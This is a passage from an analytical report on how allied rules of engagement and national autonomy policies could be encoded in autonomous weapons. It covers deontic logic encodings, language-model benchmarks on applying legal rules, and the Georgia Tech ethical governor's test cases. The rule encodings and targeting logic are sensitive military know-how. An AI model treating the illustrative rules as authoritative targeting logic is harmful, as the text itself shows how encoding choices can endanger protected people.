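The case shows that screening at headquarters did not catch everything. Australia's defence minister, Robert Hill, had said before the war that the Americans knew the Australian restrictions and "simply don't put us in an awkward position", but the pilots still faced some awkward decisions. An autonomous aircraft on the same missions would have had the assigned target and perhaps the Australian list of banned weapons, but it would also have needed some version of Pudney's drill that defined "sure".

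An Australian briefing on an earlier aborted strike made a similar point. According to remarks quoted in Ansley's *Australian pilot gives thumbs down to US bombing order*, the rules were necessary but "not of themselves sufficient" to ensure that forces uphold the law and carry out targeting policy. Compliance also depended on young pilots flying very fast, often at night.

### Self-defence and the defence of partners

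National rules on self-defence affect autonomous systems even when a coalition has authorised no attacks, because forces keep the right to defend themselves. A hostile act is an actual use of force, but allies disagree about how imminent a threat must be before it counts as hostile intent.

The 2005 American standing rules of engagement allow a unit to respond to a hostile act or to hostile intent. They define hostile intent as the threat of imminent force, but add that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. NATO's guidance has used a narrower test for self-defence, under which an attack must be under way or imminent, and "imminent" means that the need to defend is "manifest, instant and overwhelming". If someone shows hostile intent that falls short of this, NATO forces need a separate rule of engagement before they may attack. Germany attached a note to NATO's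 plan for Afghanistan that barred deadly force unless an attack was taking place or imminent, but withdrew the note in 2009.

If a car follows a convoy for half an hour while its passenger makes phone calls, an American gunner might judge that the pattern already shows hostile intent. A soldier under the narrower test would probably have to wait until a weapon appeared or the car sped up towards the convoy. Two encodings of "hostile intent" could therefore use the same predicate name and the same camera data, yet evaluate to true several minutes apart.

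Soldiers can easily misjudge a threat, even at close range. In January 2005, Australian soldiers near their embassy in Baghdad shot a man who had ignored instructions to move on. In a newspaper report reproduced by the Nautilus Institute, witnesses said he had got out of his car to inspect the damage after a minor accident. An Australian military investigation found that the soldiers had complied with their rules of engagement. The rules evidently allowed soldiers to act on how a threat appeared to them, which is common in self-defence. For a machine, someone has to decide in advance which appearances count as threatening, and failure to respond to shouting is a poor indicator.

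National rules also differ on whether a force may defend its partners. The American standing rules let units defend other American forces nearby, but only the president or the defence secretary may authorise the defence of designated foreign forces. Legislation passed in 2015 lets Japan's forces use weapons to protect the equipment of American and some other forces during activities that contribute to Japan's defence, if the partner asks and the defence minister approves. In 2006, before Australian troops joined the Dutch in southern Afghanistan, the analyst Elsina Wainwright warned that the Australians' security would depend on the Dutch rules of engagement, which the Netherlands would have to make robust enough to meet Australian needs.

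These conditions would affect the settings of a ship's missile defences. If a missile is heading for an ally's frigate a few kilometres away, the settings must specify whether that frigate is among the ships the system may defend. A human captain could ask, but the system may have only seconds to respond, so the coalition would have to obtain any national approval before the ships sailed together.

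Governments keep most of these rules secret, so a full comparison is not possible from public evidence. Australia says it keeps its rules secret because an adversary who knew the limits on its forces could endanger them. The same concern would apply to any shared software from which an enemy could recover the settings.

### National policies on autonomy in weapons

Governments have also begun to set policy on what a weapon may do by itself. These policies amount to authority tiers, which are the levels of independence in using force that a nation allows a system, starting with defensive interception. They govern how forces design, approve and field a weapon, and the rules of engagement for each operation may restrict the weapon further.

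The United States has the most detailed public policy. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last published a revision in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

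US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 edition grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but no major new limits.

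On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. An ally that matches its policy to the American wording may now have to check that policy every year.

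Some people worry about the revision because they expect allies to bear part of the risk. A week after the memorandum, the American senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire against partner forces or harm to civilians in host countries. Adversaries might trigger such incidents to make the United States lose access to bases. He also asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, which suggests that such briefings are either not routine or not well known.

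Congress may set some of the terms itself. In June, a Senate committee approved provisions that stress human judgment and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A House version would extend the directive to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). That would bring many decision aids under a policy written for weapons. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October (Price, 2026, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*).

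Other governments have published less detail, and their documents do different jobs, so the table compares main positions rather than equivalent rules.

| Country | Public document or position | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", plus senior review of most autonomous weapons |
| Britain | Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) and wider defence AI policy | Human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
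| Australia | Policy settings for AI in defence (March 2026) | Lawful use, values-based principles and proportionate controls |
| Japan | Defence ministry guidelines on AI in equipment (2025) | Legal and technical review; no fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| India | Armed forces' framework for evaluating trustworthy AI (2024) | General tests such as reliability, safety and transparency |
| France | Defence ethics committee's opinion (2021) and ministers' statements | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; partial autonomy under human command |

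France has ruled out "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, but its ethics committee defined these narrowly, as weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without any human assessment of the situation. A loitering munition that searches a fixed area for a fixed type of radar would probably fall outside that definition, even though it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. France might therefore field the same munition as the United States, which has no such ban. India has been more sceptical of international rules and voted against the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, but what its commanders may do with a particular system cannot be inferred from that vote.

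Australia shows what happens when a country has principles but no operating standard. The Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in March 2026. An article published later that year in The Cove, the Australian Army's online forum for professional discussion, argues that published doctrine still does not explain how to apply the policy to a target recommended by AI. It contends that, in practice, Australian commanders adopt whichever standard a partner has built into the targeting tool.

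The article describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a strike that a partner's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. A partner's intelligence cell has watched the target for sixteen hours, and the Australian legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" and has to invent a procedure for checking. The article proposes, among other measures, a short script in which the legal officer asks whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the tool reflects.

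The Cove considers the American, British and NATO formulas closely related because all three rest on the same law of armed conflict. It says they differ in procedure, training and record-keeping. This seems right, so replacing "judgment" with "control" in a shared policy would resolve very little. A coalition needs to know who must look at a recommendation, for how long and with what evidence.

Britain and the United States announced a partnership on AI and autonomy in September 2026, partly to make their forces more interoperable. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, note that Britain relies on American technology and that some British policymakers fear a "kill switch". A country that depends on an ally's software also depends on that ally to let it change the settings that encode its own rules.

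### Command culture and trust in machines

A coalition could list written caveats, approval authorities and the published text of each autonomy policy in a table, with gaps where governments keep information secret, but the table could not capture the habits that officers learn in training and rarely write down.

How far commanders delegate is the easiest of these habits to observe. In Afghanistan, some red card holders could decide for themselves while others had to consult their capitals, so two contingents with identical caveats could respond to the same request at very different speeds. Doctrine is a poor guide to how much an army delegates. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) compares how the American, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command, and finds that each army's culture shaped what mission command became in practice. His evidence is about commanding people,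 so it does not show that a commander who trusts a lieutenant to improvise will give a drone the same freedom.

Countries also differ on whether forces may take an action that their rules of engagement don't mention. The Sanremo approach generally treats the omission as a refusal of permission. Under the American standing rules, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the authority to approve it. If a Canadian and an American officer receive the same list of rules with no entry on electronic jamming, the Canadian may ask for permission while the American goes ahead. In software, the default value for a missing rule determines which approach the system follows, and programmers may set it without knowing that national practices differ.

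Some unwritten restrictions can be recorded once somebody notices them. Soft caveats are harder to record because they consist of what a unit decides not to attempt. A record of its past missions would show that the unit avoided certain villages, but not whether it feared casualties, press coverage or a parliamentary debate at home. A planning tool trained on that record might keep steering missions away from those villages after the political concern had passed.

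There is even less evidence on trust in machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn ran an identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The result supports training operators, but the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not soldiers in combat, so it cannot be used to rank allied armies by how much they trust machines.

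The most discussed military case, Israel's use of a system called Lavender, is disputed. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that personnel approved Lavender's targeting recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that its systems help human analysts without replacing them. The Cove, drawing on the analyst Peter Layton, argues that such tools can lead people to favour what the machine can measure and the targets that are easiest to strike. Even if the twenty-second figure is right, it comes from one force in one war and may not apply to others.

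A coalition would learn more by giving operators from several allied forces the same recommendations, including some wrong ones, and recording how often and how quickly they approved each. Without this test, planners who want a person to approve each strike cannot know whether that safeguard is equally strong in every contingent.

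## Translating written orders into logic

Before allies can compare or combine their rules in software, someone has to translate each rule from English into logic. For example, a short American rule in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* covers declared hostile forces, which are groups that an authorised American official has designated as hostile, so that troops may attack their members without waiting for a threatening act. A person identified as part of such a force "may be engaged, unless surrendering or hors de combat due to sickness or wounds". *Hors de combat* is French for "out of the fight".

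### One rule, step by step

The translator first splits the sentence into parts. The actor is an American unit, and the action is engaging a person. The condition is that someone has identified the person as part of a declared hostile force. The exception covers anyone who is surrendering, or who is too sick or badly wounded to fight.

Next, the translator decides whether the rule is an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. Deontic logic, a family of formal logics for such rules, adds operators to ordinary logic, written here as O for obligatory, P for permitted and F for forbidden. According to *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and others developed it from the 1950s, and scholars have mostly used it to analyse law. The word "may" makes the American rule a permission, so a unit that holds its fire does not break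 it. If the translator wrote O by mistake, a drone running the encoding would have to attack every hostile fighter it found.

"Unless" is harder to translate. Read literally, it only withholds the permission from people who are surrendering, whereas the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on them. The difference matters only when another rule permits force, for example against anyone who enters a closed military zone. If a surrendering fighter walks into that zone, the literal encoding lets the unit shoot him, because nothing in it forbids the attack. A correct encoding needs a separate prohibition, which the sentence does not state. The translator has to know the law to add it, which is one reason two people can encode the same order differently.

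Each remaining term then becomes a predicate.

| Words in the rule | Predicate | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "Declared hostile force" | An authorised official has declared force *f* hostile | A written order |
| "Identified" | Someone has identified person *x* as part of *f* | Sensors, intelligence or a person's judgment |
| "Surrendering" | *x* is surrendering | A person or a classifier, using an agreed set of signs |
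| "Hors de combat" | Sickness or wounds have put *x* out of action | A judgment about how badly hurt *x* is |
| "Engaged" | The unit engages *x* | A list of the weapons and actions that count |

Only the first is a simple lookup, and the second also needs a certainty threshold.

Some of these definitions are rules themselves. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) separates regulative rules, which govern conduct, from constitutive rules, which establish what counts as what. "Do not attack people who are surrendering" is regulative, while "raising a white flag counts as surrendering" is constitutive. Two allies with the same ban could therefore protect different people if only one of them counts a white flag as surrender.

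### Why if-then rules fail when they conflict

Suppose the translator writes two ordinary if-then statements. If a person belongs to a declared hostile force, the unit may engage him. If a person is surrendering, the unit may not engage him. When a hostile fighter surrenders, both conditions are true, and the system derives that the unit both may and may not engage him.

In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the system could "prove" that the unit may shell a hospital. Ordinary program code would instead act on whichever line the programmer had put first (or last, depending on the design), and an officer reading the order would not know that the fighter's life depended on the sequence of the lines.

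Standard deontic logic does not resolve the conflict when one order permits an attack and another forbids it. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) explains that this logic treats an action as obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, and as forbidden if it happens in none. A permitted action happens in at least one ideal world, so no set of ideal worlds can satisfy both orders.

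One remedy is to put the exceptions into the condition: if the person is hostile, and is not surrendering, and is not out of action, then the unit may engage him. This works well for one rule with two exceptions, but ROE contain many rules, and staffs add and remove them during an operation. For each new exception, an engineer would have to edit every permission it affects. If the engineer missed one, the encoded rules would still permit an attack that the new order forbids.

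*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic, in which a theory consists of facts, rules and a ranking of the rules. A strict rule always applies when its conditions are true. A defeasible rule applies unless an exception or a conflicting, higher-ranked rule overrides it. Defeaters block a conclusion without proving the opposite.

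The American rule might look like this, with three invented additions. Rule r4 is a local order to protect a hospital, r5 is a simple version of unit self-defence, and d1 is a defeater for cases where a drone's camera does not show the person clearly.

```
r1   part of a declared hostile force      =>   P engage
r2   surrendering                          ->   F engage
r3   out of action (sick or wounded)       ->   F engage
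r4   within 500 metres of the hospital     =>   F engage
r5   attacking the unit                    =>   P engage
d1   camera view blocked                   ~>   no P engage

Ranking: r4 > r1,  r5 > r4,  r5 > d1
```

The single arrows mark strict rules, the double arrows defeasible rules and the wavy arrow a defeater. To decide whether the unit may engage someone, a theorem prover searches for a permission whose condition is true, then for opposing rules whose conditions are also true. The permission holds only if a higher-ranked permission defeats each opposing rule, and nothing can defeat a strict prohibition.

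| Facts about the person | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | r1 | Permitted |
| Hostile, surrendering | r1, r2 | Forbidden |
| Hostile, near the hospital | r1, r4 | Forbidden |
| Hostile, near the hospital, attacking the unit | r1, r4, r5 | Permitted |
| Hostile, camera view blocked | r1, d1 | Neither |

An engineer can now add an exception by writing one new rule and ranking it, without touching r1. The contradiction has gone too. (A real encoding would also need rules on proportionality, which might forbid the fourth attack.)

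However, defeasible rules shift the burden of proof. When the exceptions were part of the condition, the system had to establish that the fighter was not surrendering before it could fire, whereas under r1 it may fire unless something shows that he is. r1 would therefore permit a drone to fire even if it had never checked for a surrender. The defeater d1 covers the case of a blocked camera, but the engineer would have to think of every other reason the drone might miss a surrender, or make "someone has checked for signs of surrender" a condition of r1.

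Strict rules carry a different risk, because no ranking can repair a bad definition of a term they use. If the encoding counts a white flag as surrender whatever else the person does, the strict rule r2 would stop the unit from returning fire at a man who waves a flag while shooting. The definition of surrender has to require that the person has stopped fighting.

### Which rule wins

The ranking in the example was easy to choose, but rules in a full set of ROE can clash in several ways. Two messages may give opposite instructions about the same bridge. A permission to attack hostile vehicles may conflict with a ban on attacking ambulances, which covers only some of those vehicles. Two rules may also overlap only in part, as when one permits attacks on hostile vehicles and another forbids firing near a hospital. Software can search an encoding for such clashes, but someone still has to decide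 which rule prevails.

Olson and colleagues list three common methods for resolving conflicts between rules, all borrowed from legal tradition: preferring the more specific rule, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. Preferring the more specific rule resolves the ambulance case but not the hospital case, where neither rule is a narrower version of the other.

Ranking conflicting orders by authority gives the wrong answer for some ordinary military orders. If a general permits mortar fire and a colonel under his command bans it near a market, the ban stands because subordinates may tighten the rules they receive. Following the most recent order gives the right answer here but fails if the colonel later tries to lift a ban that the general imposed. In the calculus that Olson and colleagues propose, the later of two directly conflicting instructions always takes precedence.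 That suits their example of a sister changing her mind about help in the kitchen better than it suits a chain of command. An encoding of ROE needs to keep a restriction in force until the officer who imposed it, or a superior, lifts it.

Self-defence complicates even that. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, limits on the mission do not affect an American commander's right and obligation to defend the unit, so r5 ranks above r4. But a unit commander may limit *individual* self-defence by members of the unit. The encoding therefore has to record whether a soldier is firing to defend himself or the unit, which may be hard to determine when both are under fire.

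The calculus is more useful for the subtler question of how a rule about a general action applies to specific versions of it. A prohibition covers every version, so a ban on engaging someone also bans engaging him with a mortar. An obligation does not automatically require any particular version. A commander who must defend the unit need not shoot, because withdrawing might also defend it. Permission does not automatically extend to every version either. In standard deontic logic, "the unit may engage him" means only that at least one way of doing so is acceptable. An American officer would normally read it as leaving the choice of lawful weapon to the unit, so the encoding has to state explicitly that the unit may choose.

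### Actions that no rule mentions

When the camera's view is blocked, the example rules neither permit nor prohibit the action. The same thing happens when no rule covers an action. In both cases, the system must still do something.

In standard deontic logic, "permitted" means "not forbidden". A system built on that definition would fire at the fighter it could not see, because d1 removes the express permission without creating a ban. A system that acts only on express permission would hold its fire.

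The American rules generally allow more by default than the Sanremo approach does, but their default varies with the type of action. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, commanders can modify the standing rules through "supplemental measures". Measures that only the president, the defence secretary or a combatant commander may approve are generally permissive, so the tactic or weapon is off limits until one of them allows it. Those delegated to subordinate commanders are all restrictive, so the tactic is available until someone limits it. An encoding therefore needs a separate default for each type of action, because a single default would misstate one of these groups. The list of which actions belong to which group is partly classified.

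When the rules don't say whether a weapon may be released, it is safer to treat release as forbidden, since a person can grant a missing permission but cannot undo a strike. But that default might also stop a drone from laying smoke to cover the evacuation of wounded soldiers, because nobody drafting the rules had considered it.

### DARPA's programme for writing rules in English

Few military lawyers can write this notation, and few programmers know the law well enough to write it for them. The *Human-Machine Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops* (CODORD) programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aims to let people write obligations, permissions and prohibitions in English and have software translate them into a logical language. DARPA hopes the resulting system could check compliance with orders, laws, policies and ethics, and explain and verify its conclusions.

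Most of the uses DARPA names are directly relevant to coalitions: applying ROE in changing situations, preserving the commander's intent as it passes down the chain of command, and handling "subtle but crucial differences in legal and command authorities" between allies during joint operations. The other use is intelligence analysis. These are all aims, and DARPA's list of papers contains no demonstration of any of them.

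The papers come from teams at the University of Southern California, the defence contractor RTX BBN Technologies and the research institute SRI International. SRI's paper is an unpublished manuscript on translating regulations into logic programs and automatically repairing the errors. Three of the others test how well language models apply written rules.

#### DeonticBench

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks, each with a legal text or policy, the facts of a case and a question. A model could answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language built on facts and rules, and have a solver work out the answer. In some trials the model first received worked examples of such programs.

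The main results come from small "hard" sets. The table gives the best result among the eight general-purpose models. Percentages are the share of answers correct to within a dollar. The other scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to both possible answers.

| Rules | All tasks | Hard tasks | Best score | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax, amount owed | 100 | 35 | 44.4% | o3, Prolog without examples |
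| Federal income tax, true or false claims | 276 | 30 | 70.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct answer |
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 90.8% | o3, Prolog with examples |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 46.8 | GPT-5.1, Prolog with examples |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 71.5 | GPT-5.1, direct answer |

Specialist coding models did slightly better on two of these sets, with 45.8% on the tax sums and 95.5% on baggage fees.

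These scores understate what the models could do on ordinary cases. To find hard tasks, Dou and colleagues ran three of the same models on every problem, kept problems on which at least one attempt failed, and then removed ambiguous ones by hand. The sets are also small, so the margin of error on the tax sums is about 15 points either way. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

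For ROE, the types of error matter more than the scores. Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that three leading models failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule, although the texts averaged only about 600 tokens, or roughly a page. In the tax calculations, the most common error was to choose the right rule but encode the facts wrongly, for example by misstating a family relationship. A military equivalent would be a program that correctly bans attacks on surrendering fighters but records a man with his hands up as still fighting.

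In the benchmark, many wrong answers came from programs that ran without error. Prolog at least produced more visible failures, because badly written programs often would not run. A weapon that stops because its rules will not compile is safer than one that runs the wrong rules.

The benchmark is also harder than CODORD's intended use in one respect, because a model had to write a new program for every case with no lawyer to correct it, whereas a military staff could translate each rule once and check it before the operation. But it is easier in that every task has a known answer, while most situations that ROE are meant to cover do not. Dou and colleagues kept a reference program only if its final answer matched the known one.

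#### Letting the model search the rules

In a follow-up in *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) saved the whole statute as a file instead of putting it in the prompt. The model worked as an agent, meaning software that takes a series of steps by itself, and could search the file, read passages and run calculations.

This helped the leading commercial models. With the better of the two main agent set-ups, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax calculations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. The smallest open model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. Dou and colleagues conclude that the tools help strong models and harm weaker ones, which spend more effort reaching the same wrong answers.

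Their own results do not fit that conclusion neatly. The largest open model in the same family, Qwen3.5-397B, rose from 53% to 77%, the highest score of any model on the tax sums. Many of the open models' failures were also due to slowness. With that set-up, about a quarter of their attempts ran past the ten-minute limit and were counted as wrong. Slowness is a defect in a decision aid that has ninety seconds to respond, but it is not evidence that the model misread the law.

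The two papers also report different baselines. GPT-5.1, answering directly, scored 28% on the hard baggage tasks in *DeonticBench* and 86% in *DAR*. Because the same model's scores differ so much on the same rules, neither should be used to judge whether a model is fit to apply military orders.

#### LOGicalThought

*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; DARPA lists a 2026 workshop version) describes the system that comes closest to the notation in the worked example. A language model picks out the relevant rules and makes a map of their concepts and the facts of the case. It then writes a program for ErgoAI, a logic engine that supports defeasible rules. The engine runs whatever part of the program compiles, and the language model uses the map, the program and any answers from the engine to decide whether a statement follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

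Nananukul and colleagues tested six models on contracts, tax law, clinical trial reports and the Dungeons & Dragons rulebook. Accuracy with their system was about 12 percentage points higher than the average of the simpler methods and about 4 points higher than the best of them. The best models reached 95% on the game rules, 74% on tax and 70% on contracts. Questions with exceptions, which matter most for ROE, showed the smallest peak gain (5.5 points). On contract questions with exceptions, the system did slightly worse than the best simpler method.

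Two features of the design would be dangerous in a weapon. First, the system discards rules that do not compile. If r1 compiled and r2 did not, the remaining program would permit an attack on a surrendering fighter, even if the map of concepts still contained the ban. Second, the language model gives the final verdict, so a correct proof does not guarantee a correct verdict. Nananukul and colleagues compared the system with ordinary step-by-step prompting on cases where the two methods disagreed. In 28% of these cases, the system's final answer was wrong even though a language model acting as judge rated its reasoning as sound.

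None of the texts in these three papers is military, and the closest to combat is Dungeons & Dragons. Tax law and ROE share features such as exceptions, cross-references and definitions in other documents, so the results are relevant. But tax law, unlike ROE, defines most of its terms at length, and a system applying ROE may also have to detect adversaries who are trying to hide from it.

### Schieman's objections

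Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point doubts that translation is the main difficulty. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) responds to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who devised a format for encoding the constraints of the law of armed conflict and argued that robots might obey that law more consistently than soldiers. Schieman accepts that greater consistency would be a good reason to build autonomous weapons, but he argues that following the law takes abilities that people underestimate because they use them without effort. He raises three problems and calls none of them insoluble.

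The law contains commands, permissions, definitions and broad principles. Some are concrete enough that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, while others, such as "treat people with respect", generate countless narrower rules. Schieman thinks people grasp these differences intuitively but would struggle to formalise them.

Defeasible deontic logic solves part of this problem because it has separate forms for permissions, prohibitions, definitions, exceptions and rules that allow no exceptions. However, it has no method for deriving concrete rules from an abstract principle. Language models can propose such rules, but their performance varies greatly with the kind of text. In *DeonticBench*, o3 scored 91% on baggage fees and 15% on tax calculations using the same method, Prolog with worked examples. A good result on one kind of rule is therefore weak evidence about another,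 and a military encoding would need tests on each kind of rule it contains.

Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that the whole effect of this rule depends on the word "reasonable", whose meaning reflects a community's norms. Ordinary speech also leaves exceptions unstated. When Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he probably means that his son should never hit anyone who isn't physically hurting him, and he finds even that hard to state precisely.

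Language models are much better at interpreting words like "surrendering" than the software earlier critics had in mind, because they learn from how people use words in context. A model could list plausible meanings and suggest cases that the drafters had overlooked. But it can't determine which meaning a particular government intends, and a coalition includes several communities with different norms. CODORD's papers barely test this kind of interpretation. The closest test uses immigration appeals, in which officials must weigh several factors. The best score on its 28 cases was about 72, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

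**Reasoning across the whole body of law.** Soldiers rarely apply one rule by itself. Schieman gives two examples. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously", and a 1956 American field manual interprets this as a ban on assassination, which someone who had only the text of the regulation might never guess. The second example is a vehicle carrying wounded fighters without a red cross or red crescent. The emblem exists to protect the wounded, but rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers attack such vehicles, which insurgents also used to recover weapons.

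Recent models are most promising on this problem, because an agent could search a manual for the interpretation of "treacherously", and the gains in *DAR* show that searching helps strong models. But the tax statute in those tests was only about 6,000 tokens long, a tiny fraction of the treaties, manuals, national laws and orders that govern an operation. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that with much longer texts, even the best models would have to read large parts of the file for each case. The ambulance problem is even harder, because an agent that found every relevant document would still have to decide how far the purpose of one rule should limit another.

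Schieman also considers whether engineers could avoid translation by training a weapon on lawful decisions, so that it behaves lawfully without following explicit rules. He has some sympathy for this idea, but objects that the weapon might learn to avoid civilians in most circumstances rather than never to target them, and nobody could tell which rule it had learned. He adds that trained systems cope badly with unfamiliar situations. Improvements in models have somewhat weakened this second objection, but not the first.

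An explicit encoding only partly addresses the worry. A lawyer can read rule r2 and confirm that it forbids attacks on people who are surrendering, whatever the circumstances. But if a trained classifier identifies who is surrendering, the lawyer cannot read what it has learned. It may, for example, recognise raised hands only in daylight.

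## Checking a proposed attack against encoded rules

Encoded rules have no effect unless the weapon checks a proposed attack against them while it can still stop. The best-documented design for this check is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, the roboticist Schieman was responding to, described with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009. They built it at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* describes the larger project as the creation of "an artificial conscience" for robotic weapons. The published tests are simulations, but the designers also published their records, algorithm and test cases, so outsiders can see where they made each translation choice, which is rare for military software.

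### How the governor works

A robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, such as dropping a bomb on a convoy. The governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sits between that software and the weapon. It cannot start an attack, but if a proposed attack breaks a rule, it replaces the attack with a harmless action, reports the broken rule to the planning software and alerts the operator.

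Each rule is a record with seven fields. The right-hand column shows a published example that protects cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Switches the rule on or off for a mission | Active |
| Short description | Tells the operator what the rule is | Cultural proximity prohibition |
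| Full description | Explains the underlying law or order | Bans attacks on cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | Sets the order in which the governor applies rules | None shown |
| Logical form | States when the rule applies | The target is identified AND is near a cultural landmark |

The descriptions are for people to read. The governor never uses them to make decisions, and the published design does not check that they match the logical form.

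The records are stored in two databases. The long-term store holds prohibitions from the law of armed conflict and the standing rules of engagement (ROE), while the short-term store holds the prohibitions and obligations in the ROE for one mission. Changes to the long-term store need special "two-key" permission, because the designers expected the law to stay much the same. For Australia in 2003, the treaty ban on mines would have belonged in the long-term store and the government's ban on cluster munitions in the short-term one. A coalition would also have to decide which nation could give the two-key permission. Recent withdrawals from the mine convention suggest that the long-term store would need changing more often than the designers assumed.

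Before the governor considers an attack, a commander must have authorised lethal force, the attack must be militarily necessary and someone must have accepted responsibility. The governor then applies this test:

```
attack passes only if   D  and  not (F1 or F2 or ... or Fn)  and  (O1 or O2 or ... or Om)
```

D is true if the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is the condition of an active prohibition, and each O is the condition of an active obligation. A single prohibition whose condition is met blocks the attack, while a single such obligation is enough to justify it. If the attack passes, another routine looks for a weapon and release point that limit civilian harm, and it can stop the attack if it finds none. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.

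Unlike a defeasible logic, this test does not rank individual rules, and every prohibition overrides every obligation. That makes the test easy to check, but it gives the wrong answer when a unit is under fire from someone near a protected hospital, because American rules let self-defence override a local restriction on the mission. The designers might accept that result for an unmanned robot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a robot needs no right of self-defence and should value civilian lives above its own survival. They still allow it to defend soldiers, and they let a human override a prohibition after accepting responsibility.

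The test also treats missing evidence differently for prohibitions and obligations. If nobody has marked a cemetery on the map, the condition "near a cultural landmark" never becomes true, so the prohibition does not block the attack. If nobody has established that a vehicle belongs to an enemy convoy, the obligation to attack convoys does not apply, and the drone holds its fire.

### The funeral in the cemetery

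In the best-known test, a simulated drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two guided bombs along a fixed route. Its ROE forbid attacks outside two "kill zones". One contains a cemetery, and the other contains a hospital and an apartment building. The designers set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

The drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the cemetery and proposes an attack. The governor records that the target is identified, is inside a kill zone, is a gathering of troops and is near a cultural landmark. The target's identification and its closeness to a cultural landmark together satisfy the logical form in the table, so the governor blocks the attack and the drone resumes its mission.

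The law in the record does not require this result, though many people would want it. The law protects cultural property from attack, and the soldiers are not cultural property. A lawyer would normally treat damage to the graves as incidental harm and weigh it against the military advantage. The code instead forbids attacks on any enemy *near* a landmark, whatever the weapon, so an enemy who learned of the rule could avoid attack by meeting in cemeteries. The logical form gives no distance for "near", and the full description does not mention cemeteries, so someone had to decide that a cemetery counts as a landmark.

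The same encoding treats the hospital differently. In another test, the drone finds an enemy convoy close to the hospital, and no prohibition blocks the attack at the first stage. The governor then rejects any release point from which the bomb would damage the hospital, and finds one from which it would not. The encoding therefore allows an attack on enemies beside a hospital if the blast misses the building, but forbids using any weapon on board against enemies in a cemetery. There is no obvious legal reason to protect a cemetery more strictly than a hospital, so the engineers probably encoded the two rules in different ways without comparing them.

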